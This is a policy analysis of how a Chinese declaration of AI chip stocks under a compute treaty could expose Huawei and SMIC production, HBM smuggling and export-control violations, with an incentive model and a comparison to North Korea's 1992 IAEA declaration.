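The TSMC correction would be large for the early years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Allowing for packaging losses, those chips would have needed roughly 2.5 to 3 million dies, so TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered nearly all of them. Washington would therefore have learned almost nothing about SMIC from a total count of Ascends at the end of 2025, but a great deal from a count by model and date with records of each batch.

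A single national total in H100-equivalents would also make the calculation impossible, because D and G depend on the chip model. About 140 of the smaller 950 dies fit on a wafer, compared with about 80 of the older ones. China could protect SMIC's figures by declaring only computing power, though that total would be harder to check.

### Published yields

CSIS's source put SMIC's yield on the 910B die at 20 per cent, or about 16 fully working dies per wafer. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported roughly 40 per cent, citing two people. CSIS's industry sources disputed the higher figure, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced speed.

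The yields of Huawei's Kirin phone chips can be used to compare the two claims. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield declines exponentially with die area. The Ascend die is about 4.9 times as large as the Kirin die, so its yield should be the Kirin yield raised to the power of 4.9. A Kirin yield of 70 per cent, the top of CSIS's range, gives 18 per cent for the Ascend. An Ascend yield of 40 per cent would need a Kirin yield of about 83 per cent. The phone figures therefore fit the 20 per cent claim better, but they also come from CSIS, so they do not confirm it independently.

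By the same rule, a process that yields 20 per cent on the old Ascend die would yield about 38 per cent on the smaller 950 die without any improvement at SMIC. If a register showed a jump in output when Huawei introduced the 950, US officials might attribute it to progress at SMIC rather than to Huawei's design change.

### Published output

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, even for 2025, which has ended. US officials put that year's output at 200,000 Ascends, which Patel and colleagues called "significantly off the mark". Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output (IEEE ComSoc, *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, 2025). Epoch AI's newer estimates are 800,000 Ascends of all kinds for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026.

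| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | 200,000 | none |
| Bloomberg's sources (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

If China had declared 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, US officials would have learned that their estimate was a quarter of the actual number. But the estimate may have covered only what SMIC could make, without the dies from TSMC. In that case, the declaration would have cleared up a misunderstanding more than it corrected an error.

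The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because Huawei changed its chips. Patel and colleagues assumed that it would run out of foreign memory and have to rely on China's small output of HBM. They mentioned slower kinds of memory but thought them unsuitable for the leading AI models. But Huawei designed the 950PR, which probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones, and Epoch AI expects it to make 750,000 of them this year. The other half of Epoch AI's total is 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, a version of the 950 with faster memory that Huawei planned for the end of the year. Huawei says it will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

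SMIC could supply far more dies than these plans need. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s would require about 4,000 wafers a month, assuming a yield of 38 per cent and the loss of a fifth of the chips in packaging. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Yield and wafer supply therefore probably do not limit Huawei's output at present, and a declaration would mainly reveal the state of its memory supply.

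### What the chips reveal about memory

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on exports of HBM to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Chinese companies expected them because the plan had leaked in August. By Patel and colleagues' count, they stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM before the deadline. South Korea's Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

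Epoch AI has estimated how much of this stock Huawei has left. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from this memory, which used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make another 280,000 910Cs, bringing the total to 890,000, or 1.15 million if Huawei had received all the stacks.

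A declaration could be checked against that ceiling. If China declared 1.3 million 910Cs, at least 150,000 would contain memory from another source, or about 1.5 million more stacks, allowing for packaging losses. Either smugglers brought those stacks in after the deadline or Chinese factories made them. Officials could ask South Korea about Samsung's distributors, and inspectors could open a few chips to see who made the memory.

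Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied HBM to China after the controls by attaching it to chips that did not work. They believe the trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM was smuggled from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, and calls the result highly speculative. It estimates that smuggled memory let Huawei save enough of its own stock to make about 150,000 extra 910Cs, and that memory smuggled in 2026 could go into 80,000 950DTs. An honest count would be much firmer than these estimates, and would give investigators a reason to look into the distributors again.

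The number of 950DTs declared would show how much progress China has made in producing its own HBM. Each chip needs four stacks of a newer type than those in the old stockpile, so the stacks must come from Chinese factories or smugglers. Epoch AI expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC to supply enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026. If China declared 600,000, Washington would learn that either CXMT was far ahead of expectations or smuggling was much larger than it had thought.

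CXMT was devoting only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even with that growth, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Beijing has already revealed some of this. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington during trade talks in 2025 to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. They took the request as confirmation that memory was the bottleneck and argued for tighter controls on it. Washington would get the same information, with figures, every quarter from a declaration broken down by chip model.

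### Imported machines and the people who maintain them

SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips mostly with foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and SMIC has never been able to buy one. It instead uses ASML's older models and prints a single layer in several passes. Chan told the committee that this severely reduces yield and raises the cost of each chip.

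According to CSIS's sources, SMIC had enough lithography machines in late 2024 to make 85,000 wafers a month, but too few American machines for etching, depositing thin layers of material, and inspecting and measuring the results. The shortage kept down the yield as well as the number of wafers, because engineers have difficulty finding the causes of defects without enough inspection machines.

SMIC reportedly got the machines from other Chinese factories. According to CSIS's sources, the chip makers SiEn and Pensun had bought American equipment after promising to use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and some of it stood unused. They negotiated a sale to SMIC in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025, and Huawei's own factory in Dongguan supplied more equipment. Transferring the equipment to SMIC would have required a new US licence. A rapid rise in declared Ascends with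 SMIC dies would be consistent with this account, and would give BIS a reason to ask what happened to the American machines in other Chinese factories.

The suppliers have reason to worry about such questions. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million over 56 shipments or attempted shipments from South Korea to SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The goods were worth about $126 million, half the penalty.

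Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and visits from the manufacturer's engineers for as long as they run, so buyers still depend on the manufacturer after the purchase. In *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argued that US controls cannot fully work while Dutch and Japanese companies continue to sell China tools, components and servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill he supports, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions and, if they refused, would use American authority over foreign products that rely on US technology.

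A quarterly declaration would let Washington measure the effect of such a law. If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's machines in January, any drop in output would begin to show in the count of finished chips around September, because production takes eight months. A steady count would suggest that SMIC could maintain the machines itself or had found another supplier, although stored dies could hide a drop for a while.

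China is also developing its own equipment. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing the first Chinese lithography machine of the kind it now buys from ASML, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype that uses extreme ultraviolet light, though commercial use is probably years away. If SMIC's output kept rising after foreign servicing stopped, US officials would have early evidence that the Chinese machines worked.

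### Why both low and high numbers are risky

Low declared numbers would show Washington that its controls were working. In his testimony, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. He presents China's shortage as proof that the controls are "biting" and recommends more of them, including the MATCH Act. If the Chinese government declared such a figure, supporters of tighter controls would no longer have to rely on an estimate.

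High numbers could weaken their case. Chan cites Huawei's plan to make 750,000 950PRs and Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips to argue that controls can slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop its progress. He wants Washington to keep the controls but devote more of its effort to strengthening American AI. A declared figure near Epoch AI's 1.5 million would support his argument.

But some analysts who believe that Huawei makes many chips want tighter controls. Patel and colleagues estimated four times as many Ascends for 2025 as US officials did, and concluded that Washington should put CXMT on the Entity List and pursue smuggled HBM. A high count can therefore draw attention to whichever supplier made it possible. Huawei plans to stack dies on top of each other, and Epoch AI expects the technique to reach the Ascend in 2030. Stacking depends on bonding machines that US controls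 mostly do not cover. If declared output rose sharply once Huawei adopted stacking, those machines would be an obvious next target for controls.

A declaration's breakdown by chip model would be more sensitive for China than its total. Washington could learn from a total of 1.5 million chips whether Huawei is doing better or worse than expected. If the declaration also listed how many were 950PRs, 950DTs and 910Cs, Washington could work out how many chips depend on Chinese HBM and how many on the old stockpile, and therefore which export control would hurt most.

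China might also have reasons to declare more chips than it has. A large number would make the controls look futile and could help persuade Washington to allow sales of better Nvidia chips before Huawei took the whole market. If a treaty set each country's future limit in proportion to its declared stock, overstating the stock would also raise China's limit. Huawei already has a commercial interest in looking strong. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascends outsell Nvidia's chips in China by the company's own estimate, but he gave no figures, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức.

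China would find it difficult to overstate its chip count in a full register, where every chip needs a serial number and an address that inspectors can visit. Overstating a national total would be easier, but the choice of chip model would matter. Claiming an extra 500,000 910Cs would imply 5 million more stacks of HBM, allowing for packaging losses, and Washington would ask who had smuggled them. Claiming an extra 500,000 950PRs would not raise that question, because Chinese factories already make the kind of memory they use in large quantities. The dies would need only about 2,000 SMIC wafers a month, too few for an outsider to notice that SMIC had never made them.

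## What Washington could do with an admission

The US government could act on a Chinese declaration without a treaty authorizing it to. US export-control law already covers most of the chips that China would list, and officials could use the declaration as they use a shipping record or an informant's tip. The Justice Department could bring criminal charges, BIS could impose fines and trade bans, and the Treasury could impose financial sanctions. Some of these measures require proof that a company knew it was breaking the rules, but others require little more than a name and an address.

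### The legal tools

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The export penalties in the table come from BIS's *Penalties*, which gives the civil maximum as of January 2025. BIS adjusts that maximum for inflation every year. The penalties for breaching sanctions come from CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulation.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
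| Criminal charges under the Export Control Reform Act | People and companies that broke the rules wilfully | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Civil penalty | Anyone who broke the rules, in any country | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Denial of export privileges | Anyone who broke the rules | A ban on taking part in trade in US-controlled goods |
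| Entity List | Foreign organisations that US officials consider a threat | A licence requirement for US-controlled goods |
| Financial sanctions | Foreign people and companies that the government names, and those who deal with them | Frozen assets for the target; for those who breach the sanctions, a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the transaction, or 20 years and $1 million if wilful |

Prosecutors would find it hard to build a criminal case on a register alone. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the Justice Department pursues wilful or knowing misconduct while BIS brings civil cases, often at the same time. BIS can fine an exporter for shipping chips without a licence, even by honest mistake. But the company with 1,000 H100s is a buyer, so its liability depends on what it knew. Under the rules, knowledge includes "an awareness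 of a high probability" of a violation, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes. A Chinese company that bought H100s from a foreign reseller in 2024, when Nvidia could not sell them to China, would struggle to claim it suspected nothing.

BIS could put the same company on the Entity List without proving any offence. The law lets the government list foreign organisations it judges to be a threat to national security or foreign policy, and no court has to approve the decision first. A declared cluster at a military laboratory could be reason enough, even if the laboratory had bought every chip lawfully.

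A listing also affects purchases from outside the United States because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad, such as Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips, if their makers used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from it. It covers a wider range of foreign goods for some listed companies, including Huawei, so a listing can cut a company off from a Taiwanese foundry as well as from Nvidia.

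This system has a gap for subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If BIS then lets the rule take effect, a parent's listing could also apply to a subsidiary that had declared its chips.

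The maximum fines could be very large. The company's 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so the civil maximum for their sale would be about $62 million. The servers in the Super Micro case cost $2.5 billion and contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock would be worth nearly $12 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $23 billion. Mondaq (2026) reports that BIS described its $252 million settlement with Applied Materials as its second-highest penalty ever. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has argued that the current maximums are too low.

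BIS could never collect anything close to $23 billion, because many of the sellers were shell companies and most of the buyers have few assets in the United States. For most of the companies involved, losing access to US-controlled goods would matter more than a fine.

### Who would pay

US prosecutors cannot put the Chinese state on trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a Chinese executive who signs an honest entry and stays at home will probably never appear in a US court. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but that an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition. They add that tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without an agreement with its government.

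The harm to Chinese AI companies would depend on how much business they do abroad. A university already on the Entity List would lose little more. ByteDance, with users around the world, and Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would suffer much more from a listing or sanctions. Large internet companies like these also have the most computing power to declare, so Beijing would be asking some of its most valuable companies to take the greatest risk.

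Washington can reach resellers in Southeast Asia and Taiwan more easily than their Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have extradition treaties with the United States, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have brought their own cases. US enforcement also extends to freight forwarders, banks and data centre operators, according to Morrison Foerster. None of these companies would have a say in what China declared, and a reseller could learn from a subpoena that its customer had reported the chips it sold.

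BIS can collect the largest fines from US suppliers, which have assets and a reputation to protect at home. Morrison Foerster notes that a US design software company, identified in other reports as Cadence, paid $95 million in penalties and gave up another $45 million over exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with their products unless they know that it plans to divert them. But they must investigate warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

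A register could create such a warning sign. Suppose BIS found 500 of a server builder's machines in the Chinese declaration and told the company which distributor had bought them. The company could no longer sell to that distributor without asking questions, and any later diversion would be much harder to excuse. Some US suppliers might therefore prefer that China declare only a national total.

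### Chinese chips and the May 2025 guidance

A Chinese company could try to avoid all this by buying only Chinese chips, but US officials consider many of those unlawful too. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, names three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns that "the use of such PRC advanced-computing ICs risks violating U.S. export controls" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). These models are only examples, and the guidance covers any chip above the US performance thresholds if its designer is headquartered in China, including any newer Ascend that exceeds them.

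Chinese designers probably use US software, and the foundries that make their chips use equipment based on US technology, so the foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to US controls. BIS concludes that the designer probably needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry, and that the foundry probably needed one to send back the finished chips. A transaction involving Huawei could also need a licence because Huawei is on the Entity List. If nobody obtained the licences, somebody broke the rules during production, and General Prohibition Ten applies to anyone who knows this and uses the chips.

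The guidance also makes it harder for a user to plead ignorance. BIS has publicly said there is a "high probability" that the chips needed a licence, wording that matches the legal test for knowledge. It advises companies to confirm with their supplier that the licences exist before using the chips. The only use it promises not to punish is technical analysis of an individual chip, such as taking one apart to see how it works. Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets the guidance as banning both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing the chips.

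A company that declared 5,000 Ascend 910Cs would thus, in the US government's view, admit to using chips that BIS had warned it about. It could be worse off than the company with 1,000 H100s, which could at least claim that its reseller had shown it a licence. An operator that obeyed Beijing's order to replace its Nvidia chips with Ascends could be exchanging chips it bought lawfully for chips that Washington presumes unlawful. Hardly any advanced chips in China would be safe to declare, apart from older Nvidia chips and the few licensed H200s.

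In its first press release on the guidance, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Within days it had removed that phrase, Fortune (2025) reports, and was referring instead to the "risks" of using Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. The new wording was closer to the guidance document, which presumes a violation but does not assert one in every case.

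China's Ministry of Commerce said that the "discriminatory nature and market-distorting essence" of the guidance had not changed, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). On 21 May the ministry warned that any organisation or individual helping to enforce the US restrictions might break Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A company in China that stopped using Ascends because of the guidance could therefore face penalties at home.

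US officials would struggle to punish every Ascend user, since Huawei may have made 800,000 of the chips in 2025 alone. None of the recent enforcement cases that Morrison Foerster reviews is about using one. The guidance matters more as a ready-made reason to act against a particular company. If officials wanted to restrict a company for other reasons, for example because its models compete with American ones, they could cite its own entry in the register against it.

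### New controls that a declaration could support

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require measures to track the location of exported advanced US chips. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bill does not prescribe a method, but researchers favour measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal.

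Suppose an exporter reports that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slower reply would not prove that the chip was in China, because network congestion also causes delays.

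Researchers quoted by Transformer estimate that the system would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive, but in September 2026 they still classed it as unused for enforcing export controls. It also gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Opponents of the bill doubted that smuggling was serious enough to justify the burden. In July 2025 industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether they would work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said earlier that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although he has since acknowledged before the Senate that smuggling happens. A Chinese declaration of several hundred thousand smuggled chips would give the bill's supporters a strong argument.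 The bill's checks would do little about chips already in China, but they could close the route by which Chinese companies had hoped to get more.

The November 2026 rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) another way to act on a declaration. Its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect on 19 November. According to BIS, the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. C4ADS found that restricted chips had reached China through Vietnam and India, which are not on the list. If US officials used the serial numbers in a Chinese register to trace many more sales through those two countries, they would have a reason to add both.

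Countries that tolerate evasion risk a licence requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that it may also downgrade their status in the US export-control system and put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore harm Washington's relations with several governments that Beijing also wants as partners.

### How Beijing could limit enforcement

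China has laws to protect its companies from foreign penalties, and in 2026 it began to use them more aggressively. On 2 May the Ministry of Commerce ordered everyone in China to disregard US sanctions against five Chinese refineries linked to trade with Iran. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes this as the first such order under rules from 2021. The order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, though they can apply for exemptions.

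Beijing could do the same for a company that Washington sanctioned because of its entry in a register. Chinese suppliers and foreign banks' subsidiaries in China would face fines if they stopped dealing with the company, and the company could sue them for damages. A large bank might still stop and pay the damages, because US authorities could cut off its access to dollars if it continued. The order also would not help the company buy more Nvidia chips.

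Order 835, a regulation from April 2026, might be more useful to Beijing against investigators. In May the Ministry of Justice used it to stop an EU investigation from gathering information in China about Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and forbade any organisation or individual to help carry out the EU's measures. Debevoise notes that the order arguably applies outside China too. Beijing could hand over an honest register under the treaty and then forbid Chinese companies to answer US questions about it. Investigators would lose the buyer's invoices, but they could still get the records of the cloud company in Southeast Asia that bought the servers first.

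China can apply pressure outside the courts by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. During the 2025 trade war, it banned exports of some of them to the United States. In May, while protesting the Ascend guidance, it began to lift that ban as part of a truce, according to AP's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). That autumn China agreed to postpone much wider controls, and in return the US suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies.

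The threat of another ban could discourage Washington from listing 50 Chinese companies the day after a declaration. It would probably do much less to protect a reseller in Malaysia or an executive at a Californian server company, because Beijing is unlikely to risk a trade truce for either. The threat also weakens as the United States finds other suppliers.

### An illustrative model of the choice

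A simple model can show when honesty would be in China's interest. The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence. Suppose that an agreement is worth V to China, and that an honest declaration costs it E through US enforcement. If China conceals its chips, the other side discovers this with probability d. China then loses the benefit of the agreement and pays a further cost, C. The expected results are:

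honesty = V − E

concealment = (1 − d) × V − d × C = V − d(V + C)

Honesty is better when E is less than d(V + C). Suppose that V is 100, C is 50 and d is 0.3, so the limit is 0.3 × 150 = 45. The table compares a low and a high cost of enforcement, with refusal of any agreement counted as zero:

| China's choice | E = 20 | E = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare honestly | 80 | 40 |
| Conceal | 55 | 55 |
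| Refuse any agreement | 0 | 0 |

China should declare honestly in the first case and conceal in the second, although the agreement is worth the same in both.

The result can change if discovery also leads to enforcement. An inspector who found hidden H100s would read their serial numbers too, so China might suffer E on top of its other losses. Concealment at E = 60 would then be worth 100 − 0.3 × (100 + 50 + 60) = 37, slightly less than the 40 for honesty. But inspectors would probably find one site, not the whole stock. If discovery led to only half of E, concealment would be worth 46, still more than honesty.

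China could also declare most of its chips and hide only the most damaging ones. Suppose that smuggled chips account for 50 of the 60 points China would lose to enforcement, and that hiding them alone lowers the chance of discovery to 0.2. China would lose 10 points for the chips it declared and an expected 0.2 × 150 = 30 through discovery. Its net payoff would be 60, which is better than under full honesty or full concealment. An incomplete register may therefore be more dangerous than a wholly false one, and the declared entries would make it look credible.

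### What would change each term

The value of the agreement, V, would be high if Chinese leaders feared superintelligence, or if they thought a limit on computing power would stop the United States from using its much larger stock. It would be lower if they doubted Washington would keep its side. But even a valuable agreement may not make China honest, because China also gets the benefit while its concealment goes undetected. Doubling V to 200 raises the limit on E from 45 to 75, as does raising the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.5 or tripling C.

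The chance of discovery, d, is much lower for a few sites of 1,000 chips than for a data centre of 100,000. It also grows over time. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each year, they would have a 41 per cent chance over five years. But discovery in the fifth year would hurt China less, because China would already have had four years of benefits.

Washington may struggle to raise C. It already refuses to sell China its best chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so it has fewer economic penalties left to threaten. Under the MIRI draft, China could also block sanctions in the treaty's council. The remaining threats, such as ending the agreement, wider financial sanctions or an attack on data centres, would harm the United States too.

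E depends mostly on the will and means of US agencies, and both have changed quickly. In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on the H200, and in November it restricted rented chips. According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still lack some of the resources it needs. A Chinese official would have to consider how both the present administration and a future one might use the register. The two governments could lower E by agreeing on an amnesty for declared chips.

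E would also fall over time for old sales, though not for continued use. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal criminal charge, so they normally couldn't charge a sale made in April 2024 after April 2029. But a company still running the chips then might commit a new breach of General Prohibition Ten each time it used them.

Even if honest reporting benefited China as a whole, it might not benefit each company. The company with 1,000 H100s would get very little of V but would suffer the consequences of its own entry. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to the company, the harm from an admission is 20, and Beijing's penalty for a false report is 50. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, honesty would be the better choice only if the harm from an admission were below 0.1 × (1 + 50), or about 5, so the company would hide its chips. Chinese inspectors would have to raise the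 chance of discovery to about 40 per cent to change that.

### Refusing any agreement

China can also refuse to sign. In the model, refusal is best when E is greater than V, the value of the agreement, and China would also expect to lose by concealing. Suppose E is 120, which is more than V. At d = 0.3, China would sign and conceal. If better inspections raised d above two thirds, it would expect to lose by concealing too, and would refuse to sign.

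Better verification therefore leads to an honest declaration only if E is lower than V. Otherwise, it discourages China from signing at all, and Washington learns nothing about Chinese chips from a declaration. The same inspections could lead to an honest declaration if the two governments first made enforcement less burdensome.

The value to China of refusing to sign could be positive or negative. China would keep its chips secret and remain free to build more, but American companies would have no limit on their computing power either. US officials might tighten export controls anyway, using their own estimates, so China could suffer part of E without declaring any chips. The more Beijing expects this, the less it would lose by signing and declaring honestly.

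## North Korea, Iraq and Libya: what happened when states declared illicit programmes

No government has declared its AI chips under a treaty, so the closest evidence of what might follow a declaration comes from weapons programmes. North Korea, Iraq and Libya each gave international inspectors an account of their secret work. Iraq and Libya had bought much of their equipment through brokers and front companies like those that now move Nvidia chips. Chinese officials would want to know what each declaration exposed, who was punished, what protection anyone had promised, and whether the declaring state gained.

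### North Korea's 90 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea had 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement but took more than six years. The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May the government sent the IAEA its initial report.

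Before the report, the agency had officially known only of a small Soviet research reactor and a test assembly, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. North Korea now listed another reactor, a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had used the plant only once, in 1990, on some damaged fuel rods. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, writes that it declared extracting 62 of the roughly 90 grams of plutonium in 86 broken rods, while Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives about 100 grams. Either amount is far too small for a bomb.

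IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant that summer, and their laboratories could tell from them when workers had extracted the plutonium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years, so t years after extraction:

americium-241 / remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

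In mid-1992 the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would have been about 5 per cent in plutonium extracted one year earlier, 10 per cent in plutonium extracted two years earlier and 16 per cent in plutonium extracted three years earlier. If North Korea had extracted plutonium only in 1990, every sample should have shown about 10 per cent. Albright reports that the samples, wiped from the boxes where workers handled fresh plutonium, pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

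The waste did not match the declared plutonium either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, and plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share. The shares differed, so the plant had probably processed other rods as well. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the two were like gloves from different pairs, and that the matching gloves must be somewhere else.

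The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra fuel came from the research reactor, it would have yielded a few tens of grams, but the larger reactor could have supplied several kilograms. Waste was the best remaining evidence because it is hard to hide. Blix estimated that extracting each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Albright thought North Korea might have extracted 6 to 13 kilograms, which at that rate would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres.

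US satellite photographs showed two places near the plant where the waste could be. At one, North Koreans had covered a structure with earth and planted trees on it. At the other, they had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, so IAEA officials who visited in September 1992 saw only one storey. On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both sites, using the agency's right to go beyond declared locations when a state's information is inadequate. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused because the sites were military and the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency's board backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

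North Korea has always denied hiding plutonium. It said that old waste from a 1970s experiment had mixed with newer waste. In a paper for a 1995 conference on the treaty, it complained that Blix had demanded the inspections before his inspectors had begun to recalculate their results (DPRK, 1995).

### What the partial report cost North Korea

Although the inspectors found the contradictions in samples from a plant that North Korea had opened to them, leaving the plant out of the declaration would have been a more obvious lie, because the press had reported the suspected plant in 1989. North Korea's mistake was probably to underestimate what the IAEA's laboratories could learn from a few wipe samples.

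The contradictions also did not prove that North Korea had a bomb's worth of plutonium. In 2008 it handed over thousands of pages of operating records. Lewis quotes Albright as saying that the records were consistent with North Korea's account, and that the CIA's claim of earlier extraction was "not supported in the record". If the records are genuine, a small inaccuracy may have been enough to start the crisis.

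An incomplete chip register would in some ways be easier to disprove than North Korea's plutonium declaration, because sales records could show exactly how many chips from an order were missing. The IAEA never got such a number from its plutonium samples. But officials would need the sales records, because an H100 contains no evidence of the other chips in its order, whereas a plutonium sample can contain evidence of undeclared plutonium.

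The inspection agreement gave North Korea some protection, but it kept a declaration confidential only if the declaration was accurate. The agreement's stated sole purpose was to verify that nuclear material did not go into weapons. The IAEA promised not to pass information to any state, except for specific information that its board needed. Blix therefore presented the evidence to the board in a closed session. Once the board had found North Korea in breach, however, the IAEA described the contradictions in a report to every member state and to the Security Council.

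The punishment was mild. The Security Council "invited" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In 1994 the IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. The United States proposed sanctions that June, after North Korea had emptied its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out what the fuel had been used for. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its programme in return for two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion, fuel oil and steps towards diplomatic relations.

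North Korea gained these promises because it could make more plutonium, and its honesty had little to do with them. Fischer notes that Washington decided it could tolerate uncertainty about the old plutonium but not further production. North Korea did not have to open the two suspected sites until much of the reactor project was complete, which would take at least five years. The IAEA still could not verify the 1992 report a decade later, according to its *Report by the Director General* (2002). The framework collapsed around the same time, and nobody finished the reactors.

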